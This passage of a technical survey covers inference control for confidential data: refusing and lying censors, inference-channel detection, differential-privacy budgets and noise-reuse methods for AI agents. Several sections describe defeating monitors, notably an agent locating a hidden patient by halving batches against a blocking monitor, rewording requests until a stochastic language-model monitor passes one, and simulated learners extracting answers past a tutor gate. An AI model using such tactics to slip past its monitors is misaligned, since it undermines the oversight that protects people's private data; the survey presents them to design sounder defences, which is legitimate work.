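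The auditor in this framework, called the censor, keeps a log of what the user knows, starting with the general knowledge the user had before the first question. When a question arrives, the censor adds each possible answer to the log in turn and checks whether a secret follows. *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Weibert, 2007) gives examples of how much a policy may have to hide. A job applicant's terminal illness must stay secret, but disclosing that the applicant is healthy does no harm. An applicant's gender must stay secret from the employer whichever it is. In a third example, Jim went to see his team play when he was supposed to be doing housework, so his wife must not find out that he even knows whether it won. A database has the same problem when the mere fact that a field is filled in reveals something secret.

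In the illness example, the censor has to refuse for healthy applicants as well as ill ones, even though the policy protects only the answer "ill". If it refused only when the applicant was ill, every refusal would reveal the illness. Because it refuses in both cases, its decision depends only on the log and the question, so this censor is simulatable.

*Refusal in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2004) extended this to databases with missing entries, where "I don't know" is a third possible answer and can also reveal a secret. Suppose a personnel office leaves the reason for an absence blank only when the employee is having cancer treatment. Someone who knows this can infer the treatment from "I don't know". To guard against such inferences, Biskup and Weibert's censor has three conditions for refusing harmless answers. They proved that any censor working under the same assumptions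 needs all three.

One definition of confidentiality requires that, for every secret, there be another possible database in which the secret isn't true and which would have given the same replies to the whole series of questions. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) reports that censors built on this principle are more secure than others. Its method met a version of this standard when questions joined conditions only with "and", but not when users could also join them with "or".

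### Refusing, lying or both

A censor can also lie. Suppose a patient has cancer but not AIDS, the policy protects each of these diagnoses, and the database has no missing entries. The table shows how three kinds of censor would reply if each question were the first in a new session.

| First question | Censor that refuses | Censor that lies | Censor that does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have AIDS or cancer? | Yes | No (a lie) | Yes |
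| Does she have AIDS? | Refused | No | No |
| Does she have cancer? | Refused | No (a lie) | No (a lie) |

The lie in the first row is necessary, even though "yes" wouldn't reveal which illness she has. If the lying censor said yes, the user could then ask whether she has AIDS. Answering yes would reveal a protected diagnosis, and answering no would lead the user to conclude that she has cancer. A censor that can't refuse would have no safe reply, so it has to deny from the start that she has either illness. With a list of ten protected illnesses, it could never let the user learn that a patient has at least one of them.

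The censor that can both lie and refuse can tell the truth in the first row, because it can refuse the follow-up. It lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when both the true answer and its opposite would. For databases with missing entries, Biskup and Weibert describe a version that refuses only if "yes", "no" and "I don't know" would all reveal a secret. Since it would then refuse whatever the truth was, the user learns nothing from the refusal.

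Combining the two methods therefore gives the user the most answers, but the user can't rely on all of them. Biskup and Weibert argue for refusing because every answer the system does give is then true, which matters to a doctor or nurse choosing a medication. The drawback is that the user notices the refusal.

For most agents, this drawback seems acceptable. An agent that receives a false "no" may use it to calculate someone's sick pay, save it to memory and pass it to another agent that can't detect the lie. The censor must also keep a record of its lies, because one contradiction could expose them. If the agent can look up the same fact in a second system that doesn't share the log, it may soon uncover the lie.

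One kind of censor in the 2015 paper avoids both refusals and lies by answering every question truthfully from a view, a prepared version of the data that users can't go outside. An agent working from such a copy never triggers a refusal that depends on a secret. The gaps in the copy must not depend on the secret either. A company could remove the reason for absence from everyone's record, but removing it only from cancer patients' records would identify them.

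### What an agent can learn from being blocked

Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees is having cancer treatment, and a monitor blocks any summary of personnel notes that mentions it. An agent asks for a summary of the notes on 500 employees. If the monitor blocks it, the patient is among those 500, and otherwise among the rest. By halving the group each time, the agent can identify the patient with ten requests, and no summary it receives mentions cancer. An agent might do this without meaning to, by splitting a blocked job into smaller batches until it finds the part that fails.

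A system can reveal that an answer is sensitive without explicitly refusing the query. If it runs a second check only on sensitive answers, those answers take longer, and a program can measure the delay. If a filter replaces an address with the name of the city only when the address is a clinic, anyone who gets the city knows that the address was sensitive. Sending a request to a human reviewer reveals just as much if only certain contents trigger the review, and the reviewer's decision can leak more if the reviewer reads the answer before deciding. When the system does refuse explicitly, a message such as "blocked for medical privacy" narrows down the reason.

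To prevent this, the builder has to apply the simulatable rule to everything the recipient can observe. The system can use one fixed refusal message and hold all replies for the same length of time. It can also send every request of a certain type, such as requests for personnel notes, to a reviewer who decides without seeing the result.

Who sees the refusal also matters. In the earlier travel claim, if a filter rejects the agent's first draft, the agent can rewrite it before sending anything, so the clerk may never find out. The clerk then learns nothing from the rejection unless the final version is noticeably vaguer or late. The agent does see the rejection, so when the agent is the recipient, every rejected draft or withheld file counts as a release.

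Retrying creates a different problem, because a language model acting as the monitor can give different verdicts on the same request, especially if the wording changes. If the monitor wrongly passes a dangerous request 5% of the time and judges each rewording independently, an agent that tries 20 versions has about a 64% chance of getting one through. The auditor should therefore store each decision and apply it to later versions of the same request, though it first has to recognize them as the same. An exact auditor for payroll totals avoids this difficulty because it compares the groups of people each query covers rather than the wording.

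### Which language-model monitors qualify

A language-model monitor can't be simulatable if it reads a draft answer before deciding whether to release it, or a retrieved document before deciding whether the agent may have it, because its decision depends on the information it is protecting. Such monitors may still catch many leaks, but their refusals reveal some information, so the builder should record those refusals on the ledger as releases.

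To qualify, a monitor's only inputs would have to be the policy, the new request and the part of the ledger that the recipient already knows. Its developer must not have trained it on the confidential records, or its verdicts could depend on memorized secrets. The verdicts may vary randomly as long as the chance of a refusal doesn't depend on the secret. Biskup and Weibert also assume that the user knows the policy. Some policies are themselves secret, such as the earlier rule about talks with a particular firm, and a refusal to discuss the firm could reveal that rule.

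Such a monitor would have to check whether any possible answer, combined with the ledger, could reveal the secret. For a payroll tool that returns only totals, it could often make a sensible decision, although Audit Expert would be more reliable. An email can contain anything, so a request to open one nearly always has a possible answer that would reveal the secret, and a monitor that followed the rule strictly would refuse to open any email.

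The builder can avoid this by basing refusals on information the recipient already has, such as which mailbox an email is in. If the monitor blocks everything in the personnel mailbox, the agent learns nothing about any particular email from a refusal. For the travel claim, the company could use the separate program described earlier for every employee's rides, so those of someone who went only to client meetings would be handled the same way as the cancer patient's. Under either rule, the agent would lose access to a lot of harmless material.

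## Using rules to work out what follows from facts and text

Most of what an agent reads isn't a total or an average, so an auditor can't combine it by algebra. It can combine it with rules that state which facts follow from which others. In the earlier travel claim, the ride records show that an employee went to 40 Grove Street, and the company's rate list shows that a cancer clinic is at that address. The builder could give the auditor two rules:

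- If a person rode to an address and an organization is at that address, the person visited the organization.
- If a person visited a cancer clinic at least three times in a month, the person is probably having cancer treatment.

The ledger already contains her four April rides when the agent asks for the rate list. The auditor adds the list to a copy of the ledger and applies the rules. One rule derives four visits to a cancer clinic, and the other derives the treatment from those visits. The auditor continues until the rules derive nothing new. Logicians call the result the closure, which is everything that follows from the starting facts. If the closure contains a protected fact, the auditor withholds the list.

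Writing rules takes much less foresight than listing forbidden combinations. The same two rules cover every address and every cancer clinic, so nobody has to think of 40 Grove Street in advance.

### Inference channels

Much of this method comes from research on multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy and show users only what their clearance allows. An inference channel lets a user work out high-level data from low-level data. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a mid-1990s review for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues describe three kinds of channel that researchers at the institute SRI distinguished. A deductive channel lets the user formally prove the secret. An abductive channel allows a proof if the user makes some further assumption. A probabilistic channel lets the user infer the secret with a probability above a set limit.

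The travel claim combines deduction, assumption and probability. We can deduce that someone used the employee's account for rides to the clinic's address. The claim also assumes that the passenger was the employee and not a relative. Whether she went as a patient or to visit a friend is a matter of probability. The two rules above look equally firm, but an auditor that treats their conclusions as certain will sometimes block a release because it has wrongly inferred an illness.

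The rules that database researchers studied most are functional dependencies, in which one field determines another. *Dynamic Disclosure Monitor (D2Mon)* (Toland, Farkas and Eastman, 2005) gives the example of a company where everyone of the same rank earns the same salary. Any user may see the names and the salaries separately, but only authorized users may see which salary belongs to which name. An unauthorized user asks for the names and ranks of people in the toy department and learns that John is a clerk. The user then asks what clerks in the appliance department earn and learns that they earn $38,000, which must also be John's salary.

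D2Mon keeps a separate history for each user. It adds the new answer to the history, applies the rules until nothing changes, and checks for forbidden pairs of name and salary. Here it finds John's, so it rejects the query and restores the old history. If it had found none, it would have released the answer and kept the enlarged history. Brodsky, Farkas and Jajodia (2000) presented an earlier Disclosure Monitor, which also added an inference engine to ordinary access controls.

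D2Mon also tracks changes in the data. If clerks' pay rises from $38,000 to $39,520, D2Mon marks the old figure in the history as out of date and no longer counts a conclusion based on it as a violation. This lets the user see more, but it is safe only if old values are harmless. In this example, a user who has heard about a 4% raise can calculate the new salary from the old one.

D2Mon uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse a query, so its refusals can reveal secrets in the way the previous section described. If a user who knows that John is a clerk asks for the salaries of clerks who earn less than $40,000, a refusal shows that John earns less than that, because D2Mon would otherwise have released an empty list.

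### Fixing the design or checking each query

A database designer can close an inference channel before anyone asks a question. In John's company, the designer could hide ranks from everyone who isn't allowed to see salaries by name. The database then doesn't have to keep a query history to protect John's salary, and users can't work it out by pooling their answers, because all the visible data together don't reveal it.

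The drawback is that the database also hides ranks from people who would never have asked about salaries, which Toland and colleagues call over-classification. Ashby and colleagues add that a designer can't reclassify what the public already knows, and that raising the secrecy of one field may open a new channel elsewhere. Su proved in 1986 that finding the labels that close every channel of this type while hiding as little as possible is NP-complete.

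SRI built a design tool called DISSECT that looked for two routes between the same pieces of data. For example, a company might keep secret which employees work for which client, but openly list which building each employee works in and which client each building serves. DISSECT would report the open route, and a person would decide whether it was equivalent to the secret one. The tool could then automatically raise the secrecy of some fields, using penalties the designer had assigned for hiding each one. Merlin, a tool from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, searched for second routes using functional dependencies, and its developers recognized that it missed genuine inferences.

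Some inference channels exist in a database's data but not in its design. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project page from the University of California, Davis, gives the example of job title and salary. Title doesn't determine salary in general, since two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may for lower-ranking jobs. A tool that checks only whether title always determines salary would miss this. The Davis researchers therefore audited users' queries together with the tables those queries returned. They wrote algorithms for five types of inference and didn't try to detect every possible one.

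Checking at query time hides less, because the auditor steps in only when a particular user is about to complete an inference. Ashby and colleagues describe an early example, LOCK Data Views, which recorded the files that low-level users had accessed. Once those users had read enough to threaten a secret, the system could raise the classification of the next result or of the file itself. Ashby and colleagues list three disadvantages of such histories: they may be too cumbersome, they catch only limited types of inference, and they need more storage the longer they are kept. They also don't stop users from colluding. Storage is a smaller problem now, but the limit on the types of inference remains. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveyed the field a few years later.

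Ashby and colleagues also report a test by Marks that needs no rules about the outside world. Suppose every employee who took rides to 40 Grove Street is also on medical leave. Some outside fact might connect the two, so the test treats the rides as a possible channel to the leave. If even one of those employees is not on leave, no rule that always holds can lead from the rides to the leave, so the leave can't be inferred with certainty. The test raises false alarms when the match is a coincidence. It also misses likely inferences. If 19 of 20 riders are on leave, it finds no channel, although a guess that a given rider is on leave would be right 95% of the time.

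### Keeping the check manageable

The closure can't always be computed. Ashby and colleagues note that for most useful systems of reasoning, a program can confirm in finite time that a secret follows, but may run forever if it doesn't. An auditor could therefore never finish checking a harmless release. Builders avoid this by limiting the form of the rules. D2Mon uses Horn clauses, which have one or more conditions and a single conclusion, and its rules can't introduce new values, so with a finite history it must eventually run out of new conclusions.

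Working out what follows may still take a long time. The rule about rank and salary compares two rows, so D2Mon originally tried nine combinations for the three rows in the example's history. With 10,000 rows, it would try 100 million. Toland and colleagues reduced this number by using the rule to identify which field must match, in this case rank, and indexing the history by that field. The monitor can then go straight from John's row to those of the other clerks. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* notes that, for a rule language designed for large databases, a similar check remains tractable as the data grow if the policy consists of simple prohibitions. It also looks for conditions under which the check remains tractable for richer policies.

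Biskup (2011), in *History-Dependent Inference Control of Queries by Dynamic Policy Adaption*, suggests doing some of the work after each release instead of before the next one. Suppose a recipient may learn any two of a project's budget, site and start date, but not all three. Once the recipient knows the budget, the auditor shortens the policy to "not both the site and the start date". After the auditor releases the site, the policy becomes "not the start date", and checking a request for the date takes only a quick look-up. The auditor no longer needs a separate record of what the recipient knows, because the shortened policy already accounts for it. Biskup works out the method in full only for a restricted kind of logic without general statements such as "everyone of the same rank earns the same", so it wouldn't be enough for John's company.

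### Finding likely inferences on the web

Hand-written rules and database constraints cover little of what people know. *Web-Based Inference Detection* (Staddon, Golle and Zimny, 2007) used the web as a substitute for that knowledge. Its starting example was a biography of Osama bin Laden that the FBI had released after removing his name. The text still contained the words "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a Google search for those words returned ten results, all about the Bin Laden family.

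They define the problem as a difference between two bodies of knowledge:

Diff(C, R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R))

C is the collection of documents someone wants to release, R is everything already public, and K is all the knowledge that follows from a collection. The difference is what a reader can learn only by combining C and R. For a cumulative auditor, C would be the ledger plus the next item.

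Nobody can compute K for the whole web, so the software approximates it with keywords. It picks out words that are frequent in the document but rare in ordinary English, searches the web for small groups of them, and checks the results for sensitive words. If it finds one, it reports the keywords that led to it to a person, who decides what to remove.

To test whether this could identify people, Staddon and colleagues took the Wikipedia biographies of 234 Californians and 106 people from Illinois and removed the subjects' names. The software searched for up to 20 keywords from each biography and looked for the name in the first three results outside Wikipedia. Ten keywords or fewer were enough to identify almost everyone. A person's associations could be as useful as their own attributes. A search for "nfl francisco pro" didn't bring up O. J. Simpson on the first page, but adding "nicole"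 and "goldman" did. People with Wikipedia biographies are unusually easy to find, so the software would probably identify far fewer ordinary employees.

In another experiment, software looked for words that suggest a medical condition. It took 30 keywords from Wikipedia's page on sexually transmitted diseases, searched for each of the 435 possible pairs, and checked whether the top result named such a disease. The top result did so for 70.34% of the pairs, compared with 24.83% for pairs of general medical terms. For alcoholism, the figures were 47.82% and 9.43%.

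The alcoholism figure is partly circular, because the keywords included "alcohol" and three related words that the software also looked for in the results. At least one of these four words appears in 110 of the 435 pairs. Even if all 110 were hits, about 30% of the remaining pairs must have been hits too, roughly three times the rate for general medical terms. The method also found a connection that a reviewer without medical training might miss: naltrexone and acamprosate are both drugs for treating alcoholism.

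False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor. When Staddon and colleagues read the pages behind the 24.83%, they found none that meaningfully connected the two medical terms with a disease. Most were lists of medical vocabulary. An auditor that blocked every pair with a hit would have blocked a quarter of these pairs for no reason. Pairs such as "transmit" and "infected" also produced hits, though those words fit many illnesses that nobody needs to hide.

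The researchers then used the software to redact the FBI biography more thoroughly. It flagged the large number of siblings and the father's career as a building magnate as revealing, but missed a statement that bin Laden might be one of 20 children. It also recommended removing "Boston", where some of his relatives lived. But the biography mentioned the city only in the name of the Boston Globe, and a reader who sees "Globe" after a black bar can guess the missing word. Once the software reached groups of four keywords, only 7% of the links it returned reflected a real inference.

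Each of the Wikipedia biographies took about 20 minutes to check, which is far too long for an agent waiting to open a file. The searches also release information, because an auditor that looked up the most distinctive words in a private ledger would send them to a search company. *MosaicLeaks* measures this kind of exposure. A company could avoid it by searching its own copy of a large collection of public documents.

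Chow, Golle and Staddon (2008), in *Detecting privacy leaks using corpus-based association rules*, refined the method by using how often words occur together to measure the strength of each inference. For example, if 1,000 pages mention both naltrexone and acamprosate, the inference to alcoholism is much stronger if 950 of them also mention alcoholism than if only 50 do. A builder could then set a threshold for that strength instead of blocking after a single hit.

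### A tutor that keeps track of solutions

In their November 2026 paper on AI tutors, Muttineni and colleagues apply the closure method to text that a language model writes. In one problem from their appendix, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for three hours and at 41 km per hour for two, and the learner has to find the total fare at 7 cents per kilometer. When the learner first brings the problem, a solver works it out and records how the steps depend on each other.

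| Step | Calculation | Skill | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distance | 54 × 3 = 162 | Multiplication | Numbers in the problem |
| Second distance | 41 × 2 = 82 | Multiplication | Numbers in the problem |
| Total distance | 162 + 82 = 244 | Addition | Both distances |
| Fare in cents | 244 × 7 = 1,708 | Multiplication | Total distance |

The ledger stores the values that the tutor has disclosed, D, and the skills that it has shown in worked solutions, M. The steps the learner can now derive are the smallest set C for which:

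C = D ∪ {v : skill(v) is in M, and everything v depends on is in C}

The learner has a step if the tutor has given its value, or if the tutor has shown the skill and the learner already has the steps that lead to it.

Suppose the learner now asks for a complete solution to a practice problem, in which the bus travels at 72 km per hour for two hours and at 35 km per hour for four, at 5 cents per kilometer. The tutor multiplies to get 144 and 140 km, adds them to get 284 km, and multiplies again to get 1,420 cents. None of these numbers appears in the assigned problem, so D stays empty. But the solution demonstrates both multiplication and addition, so the learner can multiply to get 162 and 82, add them to get 244, and multiply again to get 1,708. The learner can derive every step, including the answer, although the tutor has not stated any of them.

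Before sending a reply, a gate calculates the set that the learner could derive afterward, C′, and releases the reply only if it meets two conditions:

the final answer is not in C′, and |C′ \ S| / |V \ S| ≤ 0.5

V is the set of all steps, and S contains those the learner has solved correctly without being given the value. The second condition requires that the learner can derive at most half of the steps they haven't solved themselves. The 0.5 is a budget that a teacher could change.

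The treatment of S distinguishes learners who do the work from those who collect answers. If a learner asks for 162 and then 82, the tutor may give both, because they are half of the four steps. It must then refuse 244, which would be a third step. If the learner has calculated and submitted 162 and 82, only two steps remain, and the tutor may give 244 because it is half of those. When the gate refuses, it sends a guiding question about the earliest step it blocked.

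The rule treats all multiplication as one skill. A learner who has watched someone multiply a speed by a time may not realize that the fare also requires multiplication, so the gate sometimes overestimates what a learner can do. It underestimates learners who could already multiply and add, because it has no record of what they learned before they met the tutor.

### Matching the reply and not the request

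A gate can apply these rules only if it detects that a reply concerns a problem already on the ledger. Learners can reword a request endlessly, so Muttineni and colleagues have the gate check the tutor's draft reply rather than the request. It looks for values from the stored solution and for worked solutions with the same structure, even if the numbers differ. The gate links the two bus problems because both solutions multiply twice, add the two results, and multiply again.

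The first test was a simulation of 3,000 problems with four to eight steps. The simulated attackers had twelve sessions each and already knew roughly a third of the skills. Without the ledger, every attempt to get the answer through a renumbered problem succeeded. A ledger that recognized problems only by the wording of requests reduced the success rate to 94.1%. Comparing the values in replies as well didn't help, because a renumbered problem has different values. Adding structure comparison and stricter matching after refusals reduced the rate to 10.6%.

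The stricter matching was important because an attacker can keep trying. If the gate misses 2% of matches and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries twelve times has about a 22% chance of getting past it at least once. In the simulation, leakage was 27.1% without the stricter matching. With it, each refusal makes the gate count looser resemblances as matches for that learner and type of problem, which is meant to halve the chance of another miss. After three refusals, a 2% miss rate should fall to 0.25%.

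They also ran the gates on real replies from two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 60 four-step problems and scripted learners. They compared no gate, a gate that checks each reply for the final answer, a gate that applies the release rule but keeps no record after a session ends, and the ledger. Each cell gives Qwen's result, then Phi's.

| | No gate | Each reply | Each session | Ledger |
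|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through renumbered problems | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 8%, 18% |
| Leaks through steps split across sessions | 43%, 100% | 9%, 21% | 6%, 7% | 6%, 7% |
| Leaks to learners who ask for an answer key | 67%, 75% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Problems that honest learners finished | 99%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 98% |

Only the ledger reduced leakage through renumbered problems, and it had almost no downside for honest learners. But for requests split across sessions, it did no better than the gate that reset after each session. Muttineni and colleagues attribute this to the short problems, since a four-step problem with a budget of one half leaves little to extract over several sessions. In the simulation, which had longer problems, the ledger reduced these leaks from 33.8% to 24.6%. Most of the remaining leakage came from attackers who could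 already do some of the steps.

Lowering the ledger's limit from a half to a quarter reduced split-request leaks in the simulation further, to 13.6%, but it also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest learners finished from 94.0% to 85.9%. Lowering the limit didn't reduce leakage for the gate that kept no record between sessions, because the attacker could always start a new session.

The remaining leaks through renumbered problems occurred mostly because the gate failed to recognize the problems. In an earlier run, each tutor identified the structure of problems by itself. Phi recognized 57% of the renumbered ones, and 43% of the attacks succeeded. When a larger model did this instead, it recognized 82%, and 18% of the attacks succeeded. Phi solved every practice problem when no gate stopped it, so each problem the gate missed became a leak. Better release rules could not have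 prevented these leaks, because the gate never applied its rules to the problems it missed.

The test was narrow, since the problems came from only six arithmetic templates and the larger model never mistook one for another. A real textbook may contain dozens of problems with the same structure as the bus fare problem, such as one about the cost of two kinds of fabric, and the gate might block a legitimate example because it resembles someone's homework. A learner with two accounts would have two ledgers. Refusals might also leak information about the answer, because the gate checks each draft against the stored solution. Someone who had narrowed the fare down to three numbers could ask the tutor to discuss each and see which reply the gate withheld. Muttineni and colleagues did not test this attack.

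### Inferences that nobody has modeled

The tutor has an advantage over most auditors because solving a problem produces the rules for it. Once the solver has worked out the bus fare, the gate has every step that leads to the answer, except those in alternative methods. But no solver can list all the ways to infer that a customer is pregnant or that a company is about to be sold.

To catch the earlier email that says "the raise puts Priya level with Tom", the auditor needs software that can read it as a statement about pay and a rule that two people who earn the same have the same salary. The rule has to be written down even though it seems obvious. If either were missing, the auditor would release the email to an agent that already knows Tom's salary and could therefore work out Priya's. With both, it would catch every email that makes the comparison in a form the software can parse, but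 it would miss one that says Priya "can finally stop complaining about Tom".

Many database researchers worked on the assumption that users know only what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption and list what it leaves out, including specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. An agent built on a language model has a lot of all three.

Gaps in the rules also tend to make the auditor release too much. With rules that can only add conclusions, such as Horn clauses, leaving one out can only make the closure smaller, so the auditor may miss that an item reveals a secret. Nobody complains about these mistakes because nothing was refused, whereas users do report rules that are too broad and block harmless items. If a company adjusts its rules only in response to complaints, they will gradually become more permissive. To find missing rules, someone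 has to search for secrets that the auditor has let through.

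## Capping total leakage with noise and budgets

An auditor that can't anticipate every dangerous combination of answers can instead limit how much its answers reveal in total. It sets a leakage budget, subtracts the amount each answer reveals, and stops answering when the budget runs out. This requires a way to measure how much each answer reveals, but the auditor doesn't have to predict how the recipient will combine them. For statistics, it also has to add random noise to make the answers less precise.

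### Why a little noise is not enough

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that answers with too little noise reveal almost a whole database. Suppose a table shows which of a company's 1,000 employees belong to a union, and about half do. A system reports how many members any group of employees contains, but shifts each answer by up to 20. An attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a membership list that fits every answer to within 20. Any such list is wrong about at most 80 people.

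To see why, take the union members who are missing from the attacker's list. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count according to the list is zero. The system's answer is within 20 of both numbers, so the group has at most 40 people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly includes at most 40 nonmembers. The attacker is therefore right about at least 920 employees, while random guessing would get about 500 right.

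Nobody can ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form 2^1000 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of random groups is enough if the noise is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, about 32 here. The attacker can then find a suitable list with a linear program, the same tool an auditor can use to calculate the possible range of a salary.

This attack requires the freedom to choose any group, but many services only allow groups defined by attributes such as age and suburb. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found an attack that works under this restriction. It targets the method behind TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census data. The method adds a random whole number from a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, to each count and replaces very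 small counts with zero. If two queries cover exactly the same people, the method adds the same noise to both, so repeating a query doesn't help an attacker.

The attacker gets around this by asking about different groups that add up to the same total. Suppose a suburb's residents fall into ten age groups. The attacker asks how many residents are under 50 and how many are 50 or over, adds the answers, and then repeats this with other ways of splitting the ten age groups in two. Each sum is the suburb's true population plus two fresh pieces of noise. There are 511 possible splits, so the attacker can average the sums to remove the noise. The attacker then finds the total without one age group in the same way and subtracts it from the full total to get the exact count for that group.

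Asghar and Kaafar ran the attack on synthetic data, through a test interface with noise of up to 2. With 400 queries per count, they recovered all 107 counts in a column, including six that the method had hidden because they were too small. On an extract from the 1994 US census with noise of up to 5, they recovered 93% of the counts by age with 500 queries per count.

An auditor could look for this pattern of queries, but the attacker could hide the queries among ordinary ones or split the groups three ways. A limit on the number of queries would have to be very low, because 100 queries per count were enough to recover most of the synthetic column. The Bureau told Asghar and Kaafar that it would cap each user's queries, give guests only highly aggregated data and monitor usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar recommend making the noise grow with the number of queries instead. Averaging reduces noise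 by the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many queries require about twice as much noise for the same protection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this into a precise limit on how much any one person's record can affect the answers. A method M satisfies it if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible answers:

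Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, changing Dana's record can make any given answer at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana is in the union can become at most 62% sure of it after seeing the answer. This limit holds even if they know whether every other employee is a member. It can fail if they know only that Dana's whole team joined or stayed out together, because a count then reflects many records that all reveal Dana's.

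The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise to the answer from a Laplace distribution, in which larger errors are less likely. The average error equals the most that one person could change the answer, divided by ε. One person can change a count of union members by at most 1, so with an ε of 0.5 the count is off by 2 on average.

Salaries require much more noise. If nobody earns more than $200,000, the average error in a payroll total is $400,000 at the same ε. For the team of twelve, whose pay totals $960,000, an error that large makes the answer useless, and it also keeps the subtraction from revealing the $72,000 salary. For 10,000 employees who earn $700 million in total, the error is only about 0.06%. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups. It can't help the finance clerk in the earlier travel claim, who must pay one person exactly $42.

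Differential privacy is attractive for a cumulative auditor partly because of composition. If several answers each satisfy the definition with their own value of ε, together they satisfy it with the sum of those values. An auditor with a total budget of 1 could release ten answers at 0.1 each, or two at 0.5. After the auditor uses the whole budget, someone who started out 50% sure about Dana could be at most 73% sure.

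Nothing a recipient calculates from the answers can increase ε. Unlike exact auditing, the limit therefore covers combinations of answers that nobody has thought of, including any that a language model finds by reasoning over them in ordinary text.

Adding up the values of ε often overstates the total leakage. Suppose an auditor releases 100 counts on a total budget of 1. Under simple addition, each count gets an ε of 0.01 and has an average error of 100. Advanced composition gives a tighter limit but allows a small probability, δ, that the limit doesn't hold. With δ at one in a million, the average error falls to about 55. For 10,000 counts, the average error falls from 10,000 to about 550. With advanced composition, the noise therefore grows about tenfold when the number of counts grows 100-fold, which matches the square root in Asghar and Kaafar's analysis.

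### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The standard composition rules assume that the privacy loss of every query is fixed in advance. But an agent chooses its queries as it goes, and may request a more precise answer after seeing a surprising one. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) provides two tools for this case. A privacy filter stops the session before the total privacy loss passes a limit, and a privacy odometer reports the total so far.

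Suppose the limit is 1 and an agent asks about union membership.

| Question | ε | Average error | Total if answered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members in the company | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | Answer |
| Members in the warehouse | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | Answer |
| The warehouse again, more precisely | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | Answer |
| Members on the night shift | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Refuse |
| The night shift, less precisely | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | Answer |

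According to *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, this flexibility does not worsen the limits when the auditor adds up the values of ε, but it makes the limits slightly worse under advanced composition.

Such a filter is simulatable without any extra work, because its decisions depend only on the values of ε, which the agent knows.

The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the budget runs out. A company that renews a budget of 1 every month allows a total of 12 over a year, and e^12 is about 163,000, a limit too loose to give much protection. If the company never renews the budget, the agent eventually can't ask anything new. Separate budgets also add up when recipients share their answers, so five colleagues with a budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 5.

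Some developers have started to apply these tools to language models. *AVEC* (2025) uses odometers for a model that runs on a user's device and passes some queries to an outside model, but its developers have tested it only in simulation. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that researchers designed differential privacy and similar protections for stored data and one-time releases. An agent also passes on names, dates and individual measurements, often to several services in turn.

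### Adding noise once

TableBuilder reused its noise only when two queries covered exactly the same people. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary et al., 2026) extends this reuse to everything an agent calculates from a private value. Its system, RootGuard, adds noise to each original value once, saves the noisy copy and uses it for every later answer.

Suppose an agent sends health data to an outside service for a user who is 1.80 meters tall and weighs 81 kilograms. RootGuard might save a noisy height of 1.83 and a noisy weight of 79. If the service asks for the height 16 times, it gets 1.83 every time. If it asks for the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, it gets 23.6 instead of the true 25.0. The service could calculate 23.6 itself from the saved height and weight, so this answer reveals nothing beyond those two values. An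 agent that added fresh noise to every answer would reveal more about the true values each time.

RootGuard uses a version of differential privacy in which two values are harder to tell apart the closer they are. The service can hardly tell a height of 1.80 from 1.81, but it may be able to tell 1.50 from 1.95.

Adding fresh noise to calculated values can protect privacy poorly. Suppose a private value x lies between 1 and 100, and the service asks for 1/x. Moving x from 1 to 2 changes the result from 1 to 0.5, about half the range of possible results. Noise scaled to this range does little to hide whether x is 1 or 2. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that adding noise this way can make nearby values about 100 times easier to distinguish than the chosen ε implies.

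RootGuard was tested with eight medical formulas and data from a US health survey. The simulated attacker asked for the same value repeatedly and calculated the most likely true value. With fresh noise for each request, the attacker's error fell from 16.5% to 5.9% as the number of requests rose from 1 to 16 (the paper's introduction gives 21.8% and 6.2%). With saved noisy copies, the error didn't change.

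The attacker's error stayed constant at a level that depended on how RootGuard divided the noise. When every value had the same amount, the error was 22.4%. The full version puts less noise on the values that matter most to the medical result, and when the attacker chose the value with the least noise, the error was 15.1%. After one request, this value was slightly less protected than with fresh noise. By the fourth request, fresh noise gave less protection, with an error of 12.3%.

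RootGuard also made the medical results more accurate. In one comparison where both methods had the same total budget, based on an ε of 0.1 per turn, the average error in the medical scores was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. RootGuard's error was lower because it uses the whole budget on the original values instead of on repeated answers. But this accuracy comes with weaker protection than in the attack test, because the original values have less noise and are easier to estimate.

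The guarantee covers only numbers with known ranges that someone has declared private. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that software finds every such number in the user's text without mistakes, and they leave free text to future work. If the agent forwards an email that mentions the user's real weight, the noisy copy offers no protection. The agent must also keep using the same noisy copies for as long as the service can store the answers it receives. Drawing new noise in every session would make the averaging attack possible again, and so would drawing new noise each time the user steps on a scale and gets nearly the same weight.

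### Chains of agents

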